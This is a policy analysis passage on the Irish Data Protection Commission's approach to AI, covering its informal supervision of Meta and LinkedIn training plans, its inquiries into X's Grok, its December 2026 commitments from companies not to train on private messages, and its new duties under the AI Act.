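The arrangement is less satisfactory for users. Article 78 of the GDPR lets people challenge a regulator's legally binding decision in court if it concerns them. Recommendations to a company are not legally binding decisions, so a LinkedIn member who thinks the DPC asked for too little has no decision to appeal. Other regulators could comment on Meta's plan but could not formally object to it because there was no draft decision.

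*NOYB sends Meta a cease and desist letter over Ai optimization* makes a more political argument, that some regulators had become a "messenger for Meta" by telling people to opt out, which shifted responsibility from the company to its users. This is partly unfair to the DPC, which also obtained changes to the data and the filters. But Meta and LinkedIn kept the default they wanted, so people who did nothing had their public posts included in AI training.

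People can still complain to the DPC or sue the company, but the Cologne case shows that a regulator's decision not to intervene can help a company in court, even when the regulator attaches a disclaimer. The court cited the DPC's inaction as consistent with its own view that the training was probably lawful, although the DPC says it never found the training compliant.

The DPC argues in the annual report that prevention works better because supervision catches problems before processing begins and leads to better outcomes for individuals and the public. The Luxembourg warning about "unlearning" supports this, since a ruling three years later would do little for someone whose posts had already been used to train a model.

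LinkedIn's own history shows how slow the formal route can be. In October 2024 the DPC fined the company €310 million over behavioural analysis and targeted advertising, and LinkedIn appealed that November. The High Court agreed to settle four preliminary issues first, including whether it may consider evidence that the DPC never saw. The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge* (2026) reports that those issues were on their way to the Supreme Court in October 2026. Across all its cases in 2025, the DPC imposed nearly €531 million in fines and collected €125,000, because a court must confirm each fine before the DPC can collect it.

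The same decision also supports the critics. The DPC had found that LinkedIn could not rely on legitimate interests for its advertising. Five months later, LinkedIn presented a plan to use members' data for AI training, and its paperwork again included a legitimate interests assessment. The two uses differ, so legitimate interests could well be valid for AI training. But the DPC has not explained whether LinkedIn's balancing succeeds for that use, although it explained publicly and at length why the balancing failed for advertising.

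Delay is a strong reason to ask for changes early, but it does not justify documenting the results so thinly. The DPC could publish its recommendations and the companies' follow-up reports, with trade secrets removed, and still act before a launch. Outsiders could then judge whether the safeguards were adequate, even if they could not appeal.

### The dispute over Niamh Sweeney

Much of this work is private, so the public has to trust the people who do it. The Irish government tested that trust in autumn 2025 by appointing Niamh Sweeney as the third commissioner. She had held senior public policy posts at Facebook and WhatsApp, both part of Meta, and critics described her as a former Meta lobbyist. noyb attacked the appointment, and the ICCL complained to the European Commission that the selection process did not do enough to protect the regulator's independence.

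The Irish government replied that she had been chosen through an open competition. The European Commission said that appointing commissioners is a matter for the member states. Neither reply fully answers the objection, because an open competition can still choose someone whose background weakens public confidence, and the European Commission was describing the limits of its own role. However, the GDPR requires a transparent appointment and independent conduct in office, and it does not bar former employees of companies the authority regulates. Experience inside a large platform can also help a regulator ask better questions.

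Sweeney took office in October 2025, five months after the DPC finished reviewing Meta's training plan and three months after OpenAI launched its agent, so her appointment cannot explain how the DPC handled either. The concern about her appointment applies to later cases. It is greater for engagements than for inquiries, because the public usually has only the DPC's own summary of an engagement.

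### The inquiry into X

In April 2025, eight months after going to court over X, the DPC opened a formal inquiry into the use of EEA users' public posts on the platform to train Grok. A separate company, xAI, develops the Grok models, but the inquiry concerns the posts in the training data, which X's Irish subsidiary controls. It aims to determine whether X processed the posts lawfully, according to the Data Protection Commission (2025). It also covers transparency and purpose limitation, the rule that restricts new uses of data collected for another purpose.

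Meta and LinkedIn also train on what people post on their platforms, so the legal questions are much the same, but they changed their plans before training, while X had already trained. The DPC says it strives to treat all AI developers "in the same manner". That is a fair description if it means any company can avoid an inquiry by consulting early and accepting advice. It is less convincing for users, because whether they ever get a ruling on the use of their posts depends on how cooperative the company was.

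At the end of 2025 the DPC was still gathering information from X, after several rounds of questions. In February 2026 it opened another inquiry into the company, over sexualised images that people had apparently made with Grok without the consent of those shown, including children (Data Protection Commission (2026)). By early December 2026, twenty months after opening the training inquiry, the DPC had not announced a decision in it. If it found only that X had failed to inform its users, the decision would have little effect on Meta and LinkedIn, which sent notices. The decision would affect them too if the DPC found that legitimate interests cannot justify this kind of training, but by then both would already have trained models on their users' posts.

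## 2026: the DPC's AI report and its limits on training through agents

On 14 May 2026 Cathal Ryan, the deputy commissioner responsible for supervision, told a conference in Dublin that AI made up 25% of the DPC's engagement with controllers. Generative AI products accounted for 79% of that activity, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. That is about a fifth of all the DPC's engagement with controllers, though the Strategy never mentions generative AI. Ryan also said that the DPC would soon publish a report on its approach.

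### Five years of supervising AI

The DPC published that report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, on 25 September. It covers 2021 to 2025 and draws on the work of the Technology Multinational Supervision Unit, the DPC team that deals with large technology companies. In its announcement, the Data Protection Commission (2026) said it had assessed thousands of pages of briefings, risk assessments and other documents for about 180 AI products and services. The companies included Airbnb, Apple, DeepSeek, Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest, TikTok and X.

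The DPC's total covers a broad range of AI: language models, agents, recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next, and software that checks a user's age. It counts products, not engagements, so it can't be compared with the 498 engagements in multinational technology in 2025. The DPC reports that AI engagements increased significantly over the five years, partly because of generative AI, and most ended in recommendations.

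Transparency was the most visible problem. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, writes that 72% of the supervision function's "decisions" involved it. These are presumably recommendations, since supervision produces no formal decisions. Some companies had withheld information for reasons they thought legitimate, such as the risk that explaining how their fraud detection works could help fraudsters evade it. The DPC acknowledged this risk but told companies that explaining processing afterwards does not make up for failing to explain it beforehand.

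The DPC also objected to notices that are hard to find, are not directed at users, or belong to features people never use. The last kind is a problem in AI training, as the Bard case showed.

The other main concern was the use of legitimate interests as the legal basis for training. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) devotes about seven pages of the report to legal basis, more than to any other topic in its observations on AI. It covers the right to object separately, though the two are closely linked in practice because an objection is often the only control a user has when a company does not ask for consent. The DPC's definition of a legitimate interests assessment also singles out children, whose interests weigh more heavily against the company's.

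The DPC says its supervision secured significant improvements in all of these areas, and in data minimisation. LinkedIn's changes in 2025 are an example.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for public consultation adopted on 7 July, give companies more detailed European guidance on minimisation. Before collecting anything, a developer could consider synthetic data, set precise criteria for what it collects, and exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping. Afterwards it could filter the data or replace names with pseudonyms. The draft covers only data from outside sources, so it does not apply to training on first-party data, which a company holds from its own users. Meta and LinkedIn brought this kind of training to the DPC.

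### A "quasi-regulatory sandbox"

The DPC describes its supervision as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", meaning a voluntary arrangement that lets it influence a product's design before any processing starts. In a regulatory sandbox, companies normally test new products under a regulator's supervision, on agreed terms and for a limited time.

Norway's data protection authority has run a sandbox for "responsible AI" since 2020, taking four projects a year. Paul and Åm (2025) studied it in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, partly through the projects' exit reports. The DPC handled an average of 36 AI products a year and has issued public statements on only a few of them. The DPC's approach can reach far more companies, including the largest, but outsiders learn less about each case.

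Unlike a full sandbox, supervision by the DPC also gives companies no immunity from fines, which is arguably better for the public. Under Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, authorities may not fine a sandbox participant that follows their guidance in good faith. This protection extends to data protection law if the data protection regulator took an active part in the sandbox.

Ireland is likely to end up with both a formal AI sandbox and the DPC's informal channel for developers. Under the government's scheme of February 2026, the new national AI Office must set up a sandbox or take part in one at EU level, and the DPC would oversee any work there that involves personal data, according to the Irish Computer Society's *Ireland's New Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). Small firms and start-ups would have free, priority access to the sandbox. The largest developers will probably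 keep using the informal channel.

### How much the DPC's own account can prove

The DPC is the best available source on what companies bring to it, since hardly anyone else has read the risk assessments for 180 AI products. The DPC intends the report partly as guidelines for controllers, and it seems useful for that purpose because a developer preparing its own risk assessment can learn which mistakes the DPC keeps finding.

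The DPC goes further and concludes that early engagement is "the most effective path" to responsible innovation. The report is about companies that the DPC supervised, so without a comparison group it can't show that they did better than they would have otherwise. Meta changed its training plan while the DPC was reviewing it, but it also had to satisfy the EDPB's new opinion, other regulators were watching, and noyb was threatening to sue. The DPC's recommendations may well have been decisive, but the list of changes doesn't show whether they were.

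A good comparison group is hard to find. Companies that avoid the regulator probably differ in other ways from those that consult it, and X, the obvious example, was also under supervision. Comparing a product's European version with its American one would mix the effect of supervision with that of the GDPR.

An outside audit would be more practical. An auditor could take a random sample of engagements, compare each company's first plan with the product it launched, count how many recommendations the company had carried out, and check whether the safeguards worked. The DPC already holds many of the documents. In 2019 it promised to measure the impact of its engagement, and an audit would be one way to do that.

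The 72% figure also needs careful interpretation. It could mean that AI companies are worse at informing people than at anything else, but it could also reflect how the DPC supervises them. Supervision consists largely of reading documents, which makes a poor privacy notice easy to spot. It is much harder to judge from documents whether a filter removes health data from a training set, so the DPC may find fewer faults in filters because it sees less of them.

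### The inquiry into Grok's images

The DPC says the report also shows that it is ready to intervene urgently when companies do not deal with risks properly. Its main recent target has been X. *Ireland launches data protection probe into Grok's deepfakes* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a Paris-based non-profit found that Grok was creating sexualised images of real women and children. The DPC began talking to X when the first media reports appeared. On 16 February it notified the company of a formal inquiry, which it described as large-scale.

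The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is examining whether X complied with the basic principles of the GDPR, had a legal basis for the processing, and carried out a DPIA if one was necessary. The DPIA question also arises in the DPC's PaLM 2 inquiry into Google, but that inquiry concerns how Google developed a model, while the X inquiry concerns a finished product's effects on people who may never have used it.

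The inquiry also covers data protection by design and by default, the duty to build safeguards into a product from the start. The DPC describes this duty as the purpose of its supervision. X is on its list of supervised companies, but the DPC says its contact with X about the images began with the press coverage, which suggests that it had not reviewed this use of Grok in advance. However well the DPC runs a voluntary system, a company can consult it on one product and not on the next. The DPC appears not to have announced a decision in the inquiry by early December 2026.

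### Grok Bot and other people's data

In November the DPC intervened over another X product, the AI agent Grok Bot, this time without opening an inquiry. X had been training AI models on information the agent gathered about other people. The DPC called this a serious concern and asked X to stop. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to a POLITICO story relayed by EconoTimes in *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026) on 17 November. Gerke's German report, *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*, also describes the halt as temporary. EconoTimes does not mention X deleting data it had already used, so the outcome looks weaker than the permanent undertaking X gave the High Court in 2024.

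Agents are hard to regulate mainly because they handle the data of people other than their users. Suppose a woman emails her brother about a medical diagnosis, and he has connected an AI agent to his inbox to organise his calendar. The agent can read her message, and if the company behind it trains on what the agent reads, her diagnosis may enter a model. Her brother chose the product and could look for an opt-out, but she made no choice, has probably never heard of the agent, and may not have an account with the company.

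Most of the safeguards that the DPC obtained from Meta and LinkedIn would fail here because they depended on notices to users, objection forms and privacy settings, which work only if the company can reach the person concerned. People's reasonable expectations also weigh heavily in the balancing of interests. They count against the company, because few people expect strangers to reuse a private email they sent to a relative.

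### The commitments of 4 December

On 4 December the DPC announced commitments from companies beyond X. It said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks engaging with several global technology companies, some of which had planned to train AI models on data drawn from private message services through an agent or a similar personalised tool. After what the DPC calls extensive engagement, those companies gave "clear commitments" that they would not train on private communications.

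The DPC's language is much stronger than in 2025. It called such training a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users and said it does not comply with the GDPR. In its statement on LinkedIn, the DPC had avoided saying whether the training was lawful. This time it announced a legal conclusion without an inquiry, a draft decision or a published analysis.

That conclusion is not binding, and a company could contest it if the DPC tried to enforce it. It is still useful because the Strategy prioritises sanctions for wilful or negligent conduct, and a company that trains on private messages after 4 December will struggle to claim that it made an innocent mistake.

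The commitments on special category data are narrower. An agent might access such data by connecting to a health app, for example. The DPC told the companies that they may not train on it "unless in full compliance with the GDPR", which the law already requires. The DPC has secured commitments from "several companies" not to use special category data for training, but it does not say that every company involved has agreed, and the talks continue. The promise on private communications should cover emails about health anyway, so the gap is in data from other connected apps.

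The DPC did not name the companies, as Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* also notes, and it did not publish their commitments. It referred to companies that had planned this training, but X had reportedly already done it, so it is unclear whether X is among them. It is also unclear what counts as a private communication, such as whether the term covers a message in a group chat with hundreds of members or a summary that an agent writes after reading someone's inbox. The DPC promised to work to ensure that the companies keep their word and to take further action where necessary, but users can't check a company's compliance without the text of the commitments.

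Britain's ICO had been more open two months earlier, when it named ten developers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had changed or promised to change how they handle personal data, according to *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). It also named an eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, whose supervision it had paused after opening a formal investigation into Grok.

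The DPC's statement covers only training, so much of the third-party problem remains. Even if an agent's data is never used to train a model, the agent can still read a third party's email, store parts of it and act on it. The DPC described that access as "on an unprecedented scale" and said it would continue to assess agents with the other European regulators. It also reminded people of their right to opt out of training, which is sensible advice for account holders but doesn't help the people who write to them.

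Even so, this is probably the DPC's best result so far from supervising AI. It got several companies to change their plans within weeks, which protects people who had no way to protect themselves, even through an opt-out.

### New duties under the AI Act

The DPC is taking on more AI work under a different law, the AI Act. Ireland has split enforcement of the Act among 15 authorities, according to an editorial in The Irish Times (2026). In June 2026 the government published a bill to give the Act full effect in Ireland, as Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Bill Digest*, and the bill has since become law. The AI Office will coordinate the system and act as the point of contact, but the plan for it to enforce the Act itself was dropped, according to William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role*.

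Forvis Mazars' *Who is going to regulate AI in Ireland?* lists two roles for the DPC under the EU AI Act. As a fundamental rights authority, it can ask for the documentation that the Act requires for high-risk AI systems. As a market surveillance authority, it will check whether certain systems comply with the Act. Bird & Bird's *EU AI Act Update* indicates that the new surveillance duties cover some high-risk systems in law enforcement and related state functions that raise data protection questions.

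The DPC can't yet carry out this second role fully. Its *What is the DPC’s role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?* explains that the DPC won't have its supervision and enforcement powers until further legislation amends the 2026 Act.

These duties will do little to help the DPC's work on training data. The European Commission, not the national authorities, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, so the DPC's authority over companies such as Meta and OpenAI still comes from the GDPR. The new duties might even take staff away from that work. Kroet's *Irish privacy watchdog seeks extra funding to handle expanded role* reports that in mid-2025 the DPC said it was "critical" that its funding keep growing because of the AI Act and other digital laws.

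The DPC grew from 213 staff in early 2024 to 251 a year later. It reached 295 during 2025, according to McGinley, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *DPC Publishes Annual Report for 2025*. Staff numbers rose by about 18% in 2025, while complaints rose by 45%. AI also added to the DPC's workload, since many people now use AI tools to write to it about their complaints. The DPC has a legal duty to handle complaints but no comparable duty to hold voluntary talks with companies, so supervision is easier to cut if money runs short.

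### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The law that the DPC applies to AI training may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would state expressly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing of interests and an unconditional right to object. Another would create a limited exception for special category data that remains in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep it out.

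The EDPB already accepts legitimate interests for training in principle, so the first amendment would change less than it might seem to. The second could matter more, because it would remove much of the risk that a few sensitive posts bring a developer's whole dataset under the ban on processing special category data. It would also weaken one of the DPC's arguments for asking companies to filter more thoroughly, although companies would still have to show that they had tried to filter.

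Max Schrems of noyb sees a "land grab" in which "everything we have ever entered into digital systems" would become "fair game for AI corporations" (The Irish Times, *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*, 2026). This overstates the Commission's text, because the balancing test would remain and the DPC could still find that training on private messages fails it. But Schrems has a point about the burden on users. The more settled the legal basis becomes, the more a user's protection depends on noticing the training and objecting in time, and the correspondents of someone with an AI agent can't do either.

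The DPC has stayed fairly neutral in public. It wrote in its annual report for 2025 that innovation and regulation "can and must co-exist", which is consistent with either supporting or opposing both amendments.

### After 2027

The Strategy runs until the end of 2027, and the DPC appears not to have announced a successor, or a consultation on one, by early December 2026. If preparation takes two years, as it did last time, the DPC should have started by the end of 2025 to have a new strategy ready for January 2028. It could work faster or extend the current Strategy.
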